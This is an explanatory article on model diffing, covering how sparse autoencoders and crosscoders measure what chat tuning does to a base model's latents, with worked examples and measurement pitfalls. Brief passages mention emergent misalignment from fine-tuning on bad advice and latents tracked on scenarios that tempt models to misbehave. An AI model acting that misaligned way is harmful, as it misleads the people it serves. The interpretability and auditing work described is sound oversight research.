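# How chat tuning amplifies, suppresses and repurposes the dictionary latents a base model already has

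## What a dictionary latent is and how chat tuning can change one

A chat model such as Claude or ChatGPT starts out as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The developer then tunes the base model until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Model diffing is the study of what this tuning changes inside the network. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, which breaks the network's internal state into thousands of components called latents. Many latents have a meaning a person can recognise. For example, one may fire on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on fabricated claims. Many also appear in both the base model and the chat model. Tuning may have made such a shared latent stronger or weaker, caused it to fire on different kinds of text, or changed its effect on what the model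 writes.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, each about a word or a piece of one, and passes every token through a stack of layers. For each token, one layer passes the next a list of numbers called the activation vector. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, as its test case. This model has 26 layers, and its activation vectors have 1,152 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most of the dictionaries discussed here work on that total.

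A single entry in the list rarely means anything by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumption behind most dictionary work, which is that a concept, or "feature", corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. If two features are present with values 3 and 1, the vector is three times the direction of the first plus one times the direction of the second. The assumption requires only that features combine in this weighted sum, and the network can compute their values from the text in any way, however complicated.

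A space of 1,152 dimensions holds at most 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model can use far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks solve this through superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference. Interference stays low when features are sparse, because most concepts are absent from most text and two overlapping features seldom occur together. One of their toy networks, with five features and two dimensions, represented only the two most important features when all five were common, but represented more, with some overlap, when the features were rare.

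The smallest case, in which two features share a single axis, shows why this works. One feature pushes the value on that axis up and the other pushes it down. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers one feature from the value and the other from its negative, and goes wrong only when both features occur at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variance of each, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

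### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, use a standard form with two steps. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

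$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, with D entries, and *i* runs over the F latents in the dictionary. The vector **w**ᵢ holds the encoder weights of latent *i*, the number bᵢ is its encoder bias, and fᵢ(**x**) is its activation, which is never negative. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

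The vector **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, the thing that latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and **b**ᵈᵉᶜ is a constant offset. What the sum misses is the reconstruction error:

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

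The left-hand term is the squared length of the error. The right-hand term is a penalty on every active latent, weighted by the constant λ. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vector, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match does not reduce it. For the same reason, the right measure of a latent's strength is the product fᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖, not fᵢ alone.

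Here is an example with two-dimensional activation vectors and one latent. The encoder weights are (1, 0), the encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder direction is (1, 0) and the offset is zero. For the activation vector (2.1, 0.2), the encoder gives 2.1 − 0.1 = 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), and the error is (0.1, 0.2). The negative bias sets a threshold, so the latent is inactive whenever the vector's first component is below 0.1.

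Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. The error, which no latent describes, accounted for the remaining variance, up to 35%. Researchers who splice an SAE into a running model therefore often add the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this with a dictionary of roughly 16,000 latents for each of 26 layers, which leaves the model's outputs exactly unchanged. The error also matters when comparing two models, because a concept may appear as a latent in one model and in the error of the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the error separately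 for the base model and the chat model.

A dictionary latent is an estimate, so finding a latent for X does not guarantee that the model has a feature for X. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual tests while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. They also note that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of those tests. A change in a latent is evidence about the model only to the extent that the latent tracks something the model uses.

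### What chat tuning does

Chat tuning usually combines three kinds of training, which developers mix and repeat in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to predict the assistant's replies token by token, much as in pretraining but on different text. In preference training, people or another model compare two replies to the same prompt, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates replies, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant, scores each reply relative to the model's other replies to the same prompt.

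These stages can affect a model differently. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tuned the small model Qwen3-1.7B for 29 steps with SFT and, separately, for 29 steps with DPO. They used the same SAEs on every version to list the 10,000 strongest pairings between latents in an earlier layer and latents in a later one. When they compared each tuned model's list with the original model's, about 6% of pairings appeared in only one list for SFT and 3 to 4% for DPO. The DPO figure is barely larger than the difference between two DPO runs with different random seeds. The training data consisted of function calls, not chat, so the numbers do not carry over to a chat model, but they are a reason not to treat "tuning" as a single cause.

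### Three parts of a latent, and what can happen to each

Tuning can change when a latent fires, its strength, its direction, or any combination of these. The encoder weights and bias determine when it fires. Its strength is its activation times the length of its decoder vector, and its direction is the one the decoder writes into the reconstruction. In the two-dimensional example, the decoder vector has length 1, so strength equals activation.

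| What tuning did | Activation | Direction | What the latent contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Amplified it | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Suppressed it | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Made it fire on text where it used to be silent | 2, up from 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0), up from nothing |
| Rotated it | 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) |

Tuning amplifies a latent if it makes the latent more active on the same text, and suppresses it if it makes the latent less active. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports both, but it compares an early snapshot from post-training with the finished model, not a base model with a chat model. On test scenarios meant to tempt the model into misbehaviour, a latent for fake or suspicious content became more active over training, while one that fires on the output of "mystical"-sounding AI personas became less active. The activations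 barely changed on documents like those used in pretraining, so whether a researcher sees a change can depend on the text they use.

A change in the overall scale of the vectors can also be misleading. Minder and colleagues observe larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version. If tuning lengthens every vector by a fifth, every active latent looks somewhat amplified, even though none has grown relative to the others.

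A latent can also start firing in new contexts, but its mean activation can't distinguish this from firing more strongly in the old ones. Suppose a latent fires with activation 2 on one token in a hundred, for a mean of 0.02. The mean doubles if the latent fires at 4 on the same tokens or at 2 on twice as many, but only in the second case has it spread to new text. The contexts in which a latent fires also have no sharp boundary. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired most strongly on the bridge and more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions, so a small increase in all of a latent's activations could push weak ones above a researcher's threshold.

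Rotation is a change in the decoder direction, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the old and new directions divided by the product of their lengths. Both directions in the example have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. A cosine of 1 means no rotation, and 0 means a right angle. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report preliminary results from a crosscoder, a dictionary that learns from two models at once, on a base model and a tuned version of it. For latents with similar decoder lengths in both models, the distribution of cosines peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. They interpret the poorly aligned latents as the same features used differently by the two models.

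An unchanged dictionary does not measure rotation. Adding the old leftover of (0.1, 0.2) to the rotated latent's contribution of (1.6, 1.2) gives (1.7, 1.4). The original encoder returns 1.7 − 0.1 = 1.6, and the original decoder rebuilds (1.6, 0). The latent therefore appears to have weakened from 2 to 1.6, while the error has grown from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.1, 1.4). A researcher who looked only at activations would report mild suppression. To find the rotation, the researcher would have to retrain the decoder on the tuned model.

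### A change the dictionary cannot show

A latent's effect on the model's behaviour also depends on the layers that come after it. A later layer processes the activation vector partly through dot products with its own weights. If one set of these weights is (0.5, 0), the latent's contribution of (2, 0) gives 1. If tuning flips the weights to (−0.5, 0), the same contribution gives −1, and a latent that used to promote some output now inhibits it. The latent's firing condition, strength and direction have not changed, so an SAE on the earlier layer does not detect the difference.

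Conversely, a latent's direction can change without changing its effect on a later layer. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, warn that an entire representation might drift during tuning, rotating without any important difference. In the example, if the later weights turn through the same angle as the latent, from (0.5, 0) to (0.4, 0.3), their dot product with (1.6, 1.2) is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as before tuning, so nothing has changed for that layer even though the cosine has dropped to 0.8.

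Chen and colleagues cite a published example close to the case in which a direction survives tuning but its effect does not. In a 2024 study by Lee and others, DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxic output, without removing them. A list of the model's directions would not have shown the change. The measurements in the table should therefore be used alongside steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model runs and observing what it writes. For the same reason, "repurposed" here covers both a shared latent that fires in different contexts after tuning and one that drives different behaviour.

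### Reweighted or new

Does chat tuning mostly reweight the base model's latents, so that they are used more, less or in different contexts, or does it add latents that the base model never had? Minder and colleagues note that earlier studies lean towards reuse, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. The answer may also differ by training stage. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare three versions of a Qwen model, and finds many strongly model-specific features after SFT and mostly reweighted shared ones after RL.

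Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) borrows the diff from software engineering, where a reviewer reads the fifty lines that changed instead of the whole million. A diff likewise lets someone auditing a tuned model focus on what tuning changed. If tuning mostly reweights existing latents, the auditor can start from the base model's labelled latents and check which ones changed. But if tuning adds new latents, the base model's labels won't cover them, and they may be the source of the tuned model's new behaviour.

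## Choosing a dictionary that reads the same latent in both models

If a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another, from scratch, on its chat model, latent 4,000 in one dictionary is unrelated to latent 4,000 in the other, because each training run starts from random weights. The researcher could pair latents up afterwards by their directions or by the text they fire on, but the latents of interest, those that tuning rotated or moved to new text, would be the hardest to pair. Using a dictionary that covers both models from the start is easier, because each latent keeps its number. Researchers do this in four ways, which differ in what "the same latent" means.

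### A base-model SAE, applied unchanged

The option that needs the least compute is to train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and feed it activation vectors from both models. Each latent then has the same encoder weights, threshold and decoder direction in both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they hypothesised that the representations behind a tuned model's generalisation form during pretraining. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after further fine-tuning on good or bad advice, so both of the models they compared had already been chat-tuned.

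*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues that because a frozen SAE cannot adapt, any change in its latents must reflect a real change in the model. That is right, but the change may differ from what the latents suggest. In the two-dimensional example, the rotated latent looked like a weakened one. A frozen SAE also has no latent for a concept that tuning added, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, or the nearest old latents partly absorb it.

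The frozen SAE is well suited to finding changes in the contexts in which a latent fires. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that, for any prompt, one can check which latents are active in the tuned model but not in the base model. These latents show where the tuned model uses a concept it already had in a context where the base model did not.

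### An SAE from partway through post-training

A researcher can instead train the SAE on a snapshot saved during post-training, so that the latents include concepts introduced early in chat tuning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained this way, on a layer about two-thirds of the way up the network.

This dictionary suits a comparison between the snapshot and the finished model, the stretch of training that Anthropic examined in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is less suited to comparisons with the base model, because if early post-training removed a concept, the snapshot's SAE has no latent for it and can't show the loss. The same limit applies to SAEs trained on a finished chat model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reads Gemma 3 1B with an SAE from the model's instruction-tuned version,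 then tunes that version further on four tasks. Its results describe what more tuning does to a chat model and don't establish what chat tuning did to the base.

### A crosscoder

To train a crosscoder, the researcher runs the same text through the base model and the chat model and collects two activation vectors for each token, **x**ᵇᵃˢᵉ and **x**ᶜʰᵃᵗ. Lindsey and colleagues give the equations for several layers of one model. With two models in place of the layers, the encoder is

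$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{base}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{base} + \mathbf{w}_i^{chat}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{chat} + b_i\right)$$

It reads both vectors and returns one activation per latent. The decoder then rebuilds each vector separately:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{base} = \mathbf{b}^{base} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{base} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{chat} = \mathbf{b}^{chat} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}$$

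Training minimises the two squared errors plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}^{base}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{base} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{x}^{chat}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{chat} \rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

Minder and colleagues prefer a version of the dictionary that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents, because the penalty can make a shared latent look specific to the chat model.

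Here "the same latent" means one that fires on the same tokens in both models, though its direction may differ between them. A crosscoder can reveal this rotation because it gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative.

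A latent has the same activation fᵢ in both models, so any difference in its strength has to appear in the lengths of its decoder vectors. It contributes fᵢ**d**ᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ to the base model's reconstruction and fᵢ**d**ᵢᶜʰᵃᵗ to the chat model's, so the ratio of its strengths is ‖**d**ᵢᶜʰᵃᵗ‖ / ‖**d**ᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ on every token. If tuning made a latent twice as strong in chat but left it unchanged on web pages, it gets a single compromise ratio or splits into two latents.

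The usual summary of the two lengths is the relative norm:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\rVert,\ \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The relative norm is 0.5 when the base and chat decoder vectors are equally long, and 1 when the latent has no base decoder vector. Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if its relative norm is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. At 0.6 the chat vector is only 1.25 times as long as the base vector, so a latent that tuning amplified by half, with a relative norm of 0.67, does not count as shared. At 0.9 the chat vector is five times as long, so a latent that tuning amplified more than fivefold would count as chat-only even though the base model has it too.

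### Why a crosscoder cannot show a change in firing context

The single activation also means that no latent can be active in one model and inactive in the other. Suppose a concept lies along the direction (1, 0) in both models. In the base model, its value is 2 on recipes and 0 elsewhere. After tuning, its value is also 2 on chemistry questions.

A crosscoder might have one latent for this concept, with the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models. On recipes, an activation of 2 reconstructs both models' vectors. On a chemistry question, the base model's value is 0 and the chat model's is 2, but the latent has only one activation for both models. An activation of 2 gives a squared error of 4 in the base model, and an activation of 0 gives the same error in the chat model. An activation of 1 minimizes the total squared error, which is then 2.

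Two latents can do better, because together they rebuild every vector exactly. The recipe latent's encoder reads only the base model's value, so it fires at 2 on recipes and doesn't fire on chemistry. Its decoder vector has length 1 in both models. The chemistry latent's encoder subtracts the base model's value from the chat model's, so it fires at 2 on chemistry and doesn't fire on recipes. Its decoder vector has length 0 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Training favours this solution as long as the dictionary has no better use for the extra latent. The chemistry latent then has a relative norm of 1 and looks as if chat tuning created it, although tuning only made an existing concept fire on new text.

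Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that they cannot separate new latents learned during chat tuning from existing ones with shifted activation patterns, since the crosscoder has no mechanism for doing so. Lindsey and colleagues' count from Claude 3 Sonnet needs the same caution. They found between four and five thousand latents specific to each model, and any number of these could be old concepts in new contexts. Researchers can follow up by comparing a chat-only latent's direction with the directions of shared latents. In the example, the chemistry latent and the recipe latent point the same way in the chat model.

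### A base SAE fine-tuned onto the chat model

The remaining option is to start from a trained base SAE and continue training it on the chat model's activation vectors. Each latent in the resulting SAE is then matched to the base latent whose weights it started from. Training can change both its encoder and decoder directions, so the researcher can measure how far they rotate.

Fine-tuning a base-model SAE for the chat model also takes little training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, fine-tuned an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as one they had trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and used fewer latents per token. They did not check whether its latents were as interpretable.

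A latent can keep the same index but stop representing the same thing. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows Pythia and Gemma models through five generations of training on their own output. SAEs from before this process fit each new generation worse, and fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the gap. In Pythia, the few best latents in the fine-tuned SAE still predicted properties of the text less well than before, but the full set of latents predicted them as well as ever. The dictionary therefore still contained the information, but individual latents captured it less cleanly. In Gemma, fine-tuning largely fixed this problem. The study has only one training run per model, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be due to chance.

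Fine-tuning the dictionary on new text can also change a latent, even if the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues therefore introduce the new text and the new model in separate stages.

| Dictionary | Change in strength | Change in firing context | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | Yes, as a change in activation | Yes, for concepts the base dictionary has | No. Rotation looks like weaker activation and more error |
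| SAE from a post-training snapshot | Yes, most reliably between the snapshot and later versions | Yes, for concepts present at the snapshot | No, for the same reason |
| Crosscoder | Only as one ratio of decoder lengths for all text | No. It appears as a separate model-specific latent | Yes, from the two decoder directions |
| Base SAE fine-tuned onto the chat model | Yes, from activation times decoder length | Yes, but the encoder may have moved as well | Yes, from the old and new decoder directions |

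No row in the table has a plain yes in every column, so the choice depends on the research question. Lindsey and colleagues suspect a crosscoder is preferable when fine-tuning compute is a larger fraction of pretraining compute. A researcher who wants to know where the chat model uses concepts the base model already had should start with a frozen base SAE, then use the fine-tuned version of that SAE to study how latent directions rotate.

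### Checks before any comparison

Whichever dictionary the researcher picks, it has to fit both models about equally well. Three numbers test this. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activation vectors:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

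Here **x̄** is the mean vector and the sums run over tokens. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It is uninformative for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

The last number is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, after the researcher replaces the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction. Researchers often report the share of loss recovered:

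$$\frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}$$

L_clean is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero the loss with the vector set to zero. Setting the vector to zero damages the model so badly that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. For Mistral's chat model, Kissane and colleagues measured a clean loss of 1.70 and a zeroed loss of 10.37. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.00 would recover 97% of the difference, even though the model would be noticeably worse at predicting text. They call the zero baseline very unrealistic. Reporting the added loss directly is safer.

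*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tests a base SAE on both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE added 0.863 to the base model's loss on web text and 0.886 to the chat model's. These increases are within 3% of each other, so the SAE transfers to the chat model. Both are large, though, so the SAE may not fit either model well.

The researcher should run all the checks on both web text and chat text, because a change of text can worsen an SAE's fit more than a change of model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Feature Drift*, using SAEs they trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Moving from web text to real chatbot conversations, still on the base model, raised FVU by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model on those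 conversations added another 2 to 3%. A researcher who compared a base model on web pages with a chat model on conversations would attribute both increases to tuning.

Within a conversation, the loss check only makes sense on the model's replies. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that inserting a base SAE into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B sometimes lowered its loss on the user's messages. They attribute this to post-training, which doesn't train the model to predict users' messages and so doesn't keep its loss on them low.

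### Whether base SAEs transfer to chat models

In early tests in 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the original Gemma 2B, using web-style text, and swapped them between the base and chat versions. On Mistral and Qwen, the chat model's loss was nearly the same with the base SAE as with its own, and the reverse swap also worked. On replies to about 50 instructions, both of Mistral's SAEs reconstructed less well than on the web-style text, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE.

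The transfer failed on Gemma, which the paper attributes to an unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions. It also failed in every model on the less than 1% of tokens with extremely long activation vectors. Most of these tokens were line breaks or the marker that opens a text, and the main results exclude them.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for newer models, with qualifications that matter for model diffing. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that base SAEs did almost as well as chat SAEs on the loss over the chat model's replies, but fell further behind on FVU. They suggest that chat tuning adds some features with little effect on next-token prediction, which would raise a base SAE's FVU but hardly change the loss. If so, a researcher who checks only the loss could miss these features.

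An SAE can have a good average loss over all tokens and still distort a direction central to chat behaviour. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma SAEs from five middle layers on chat data, and the original and fine-tuned versions gave similar losses. But when the study reconstructed the direction that controls refusals, the base SAEs reached a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction (about 31 degrees off), while the fine-tuned ones reached 0.98 (about 11 degrees off).

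How well a base model's SAEs transfer also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Base SAEs transferred to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but at the deepest, layer 27, they differed clearly from the tuned model's own SAEs. Kissane and colleagues looked only at middle layers, so their result may not hold for the last ones.

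Galichin and colleagues provide the broadest test. Their base SAEs had an FVU 7 to 8% higher on the chat models with chat text than on the base models with web text. This FVU was also about 9% higher than that of SAEs trained on the chat models. The chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap might be wider with equal training. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any degradation. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which makes its base model a poor stand-in for a model that was never trained on chat.

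Outside chat tuning, transfer can fail entirely. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a dictionary from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, "effectively collapses" on fine-tuned versions, and concludes that fine-tuning altered the basis of the representation. The self-consuming training study gives reason to doubt that conclusion, because briefly adapting the old SAE closed most of an equally visible gap there. A collapse shows that the old dictionary no longer fits, but the cause could be new concepts, rotated ones or a general shift of the vectors.

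### How a failed transfer looks like a changed latent

Latents can stop firing because the dictionary fits the model poorly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) deleted weights from copies of Gemma 3 1B and applied a standard SAE to them. With the smallest half of the weights gone, FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.077, so the SAE still explained 92% of the variance, but the number of active latents per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. The same drop after chat tuning could mean widespread suppression, or equally that the concepts were still present in directions that no longer reached the old encoder's thresholds. Only a dictionary fitted to the altered model can distinguish these explanations.

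The opposite error occurs when tuning shifts all activation vectors by a constant. Take the earlier two-dimensional SAE, with encoder weights (1, 0) and bias −0.1, and let tuning add (0.5, 0) to every vector. The latent did not fire on a token with the vector (0, 0.2) before tuning. That vector is now (0.5, 0.2), and the latent fires at 0.4. Wherever it fired before, it now fires 0.5 higher. The latent appears amplified and seems to have spread to all text, though nothing specific to it has changed. FVU would hardly reveal the problem, because the reconstruction error only changes from (0, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.2), but L0 would rise because the latent is now active everywhere. Kissane and colleagues saw a pattern that fits this on Mistral's chat model, where the base SAE matched the chat SAE's loss but activated more latents.

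A few extreme tokens can inflate a latent's mean activation. In Mistral's chat model, about 0.2% of tokens have very long activation vectors, which a base SAE reconstructs badly. If a latent has a true mean activation of 0.02 and fires spuriously at 10 on those tokens, its mean doubles. These tokens should be left out of the averages and examined separately.

Misfit also complicates the evidence that tuning changes which latents fire. Galichin and colleagues fed web text to the base and chat models and kept the tokens on which the two models' activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these tokens, between 10 and 50% of the latents active in at least one model were active in both. They argue that this low overlap must mean that tuning made different latents fire, because the SAEs reconstruct the chat model's activations well.

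In the same experiment, the SAE's squared error on the chat vector was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base vectors. The SAE therefore captured part of what tuning changed, but in the worst cases the part it missed was nearly as large as the change itself. With 65,536 latents available, an SAE may also rebuild a slightly rotated vector from a different set of neighbouring latents, which could explain some of the low overlap. Before calling a latent changed, a researcher can compute the error on just the tokens where its activation differs, and repeat the comparison with an SAE fine-tuned on the chat model. If the error is no higher in the chat model and the difference remains with the fine-tuned SAE, a poor fit is unlikely to explain it.

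## Measuring which shared latents fire more or less strongly

Once a dictionary fits both models about equally well, a researcher can look for amplified and suppressed latents by comparing each latent's average activation in the two models. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but different changes inside the model can produce the same average.

### Averaging each latent over the same text

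The researcher picks a set of documents and conversations, runs every token through both versions of the model, and encodes the activation vectors from one layer with the same frozen SAE. The mean activation of latent *i* over N tokens is

$$m_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The researcher computes each latent's mean activation on the text in both models, then ranks the latents by the chat model's mean minus the base model's. Latents that tuning amplified on this text rank highest, and those it suppressed rank lowest. The passages on which these latents fire suggest what they represent.

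Both models have to be run on the same text, including the assistant's replies. If each model generates its own replies, a chat model that apologises more often will have a more active apology latent because its transcripts contain more apologies. Using one fixed set of replies for both models removes this effect, as does averaging activations over the prompts alone.

Latents can also rank differently depending on whether the change is measured as a difference or a ratio. A rise in activation from 1.0 to 1.2 is a larger difference than one from 0.001 to 0.01, but the second is a tenfold increase. Differences favour latents that fire on nearly every conversation, such as those for formatting, while ratios favour latents so rare that the result depends on a handful of tokens. Computing both is sensible, as is setting aside latents that hardly fire in either model.

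With tens of thousands of latents, some will reach the top of the list by chance. To guard against this, one can rank the latents on half of the documents and check whether the same changes appear in the other half. Each half should contain whole documents, because neighbouring tokens tend to activate the same latents, so they are not independent evidence.

### Firing rate and strength when firing

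A latent's mean activation over all tokens is m = p × s, where p is the fraction of tokens it fires on and s is its average activation on those tokens. For example, a latent that fires on 2% of tokens before tuning, with an average activation of 5 on those tokens, has a mean of 0.1.

| | Firing rate | Activation when firing | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Tuning doubled the rate | 4% | 5 | 0.20 |
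| Tuning doubled the strength | 2% | 10 | 0.20 |

Both tuned versions rank the same by mean activation, but computing p and s separately for each model distinguishes them.

The split can still mislead when tuning changes both the rate and the strength. Suppose tuning doubles a latent's activation from 5 to 10 on the 2% of tokens where it already fired, and also makes it fire at 1 on another 2%. The firing rate is now 4%, and the average activation when firing is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. A researcher would conclude that the rate doubled and the strength rose by only a tenth, although the latent became twice as strong everywhere it used to fire.

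Comparing the models token by token avoids this. Because both models read the same text, each token falls into one of four groups: the latent fires in both models, only in the chat model, only in the base model, or in neither. The change in the mean is exactly

$$m^{chat}-m^{base} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{both}\left(f^{chat}-f^{base}\right) + \sum_{chat\ only} f^{chat} - \sum_{base\ only} f^{base}\right]$$

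In the example, the tokens where the latent fires in both models contribute 0.02 × (10 − 5) = 0.10 to the increase, and the new tokens contribute 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. So five sixths of the increase comes from the latent firing more strongly on tokens where it already fired. The new tokens need closer inspection, since they could show a new use for the latent or just values that rose slightly above the encoder's threshold.

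### The crosscoder version

A crosscoder latent has the same firing rate in both models, so only its strength can differ, and the relative norm summarises that difference. If r is the length of the chat decoder vector divided by the length of the base one, the relative norm is

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{1}{2r}\ \text{ for } r \ge 1, \qquad \Delta = \frac{r}{2}\ \text{ for } r < 1$$

This rearranges the earlier formula to give the amplification factor directly from the relative norm. The bands that Minder and colleagues use then correspond to the following factors.

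| Relative norm | Strength in chat model ÷ strength in base model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | Base-only |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | None |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.25 | Shared |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.25 to 5 | None |
| 0.9 to 1 | 5 and above | Chat-only |

A latent that tuning made twice as strong has a relative norm of 0.75 and gets no label. The bands are for finding latents that belong to one model, and Minder and colleagues concentrate on the chat-only group. They say they left the shared latents relatively unexplored. The two unlabelled bands are a good place to start looking for amplification and suppression, because the clearest cases ought to be there.

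Minder and colleagues warn that the sparsity penalty used to train a crosscoder can shrink a latent's base decoder vector to zero if the latent contributes less to the base model than to the chat model. A moderately amplified latent would then have a relative norm of 1 and be mistaken for a new one. The version trained without the penalty has no such pressure to shrink short vectors.

### When all the activation vectors get longer

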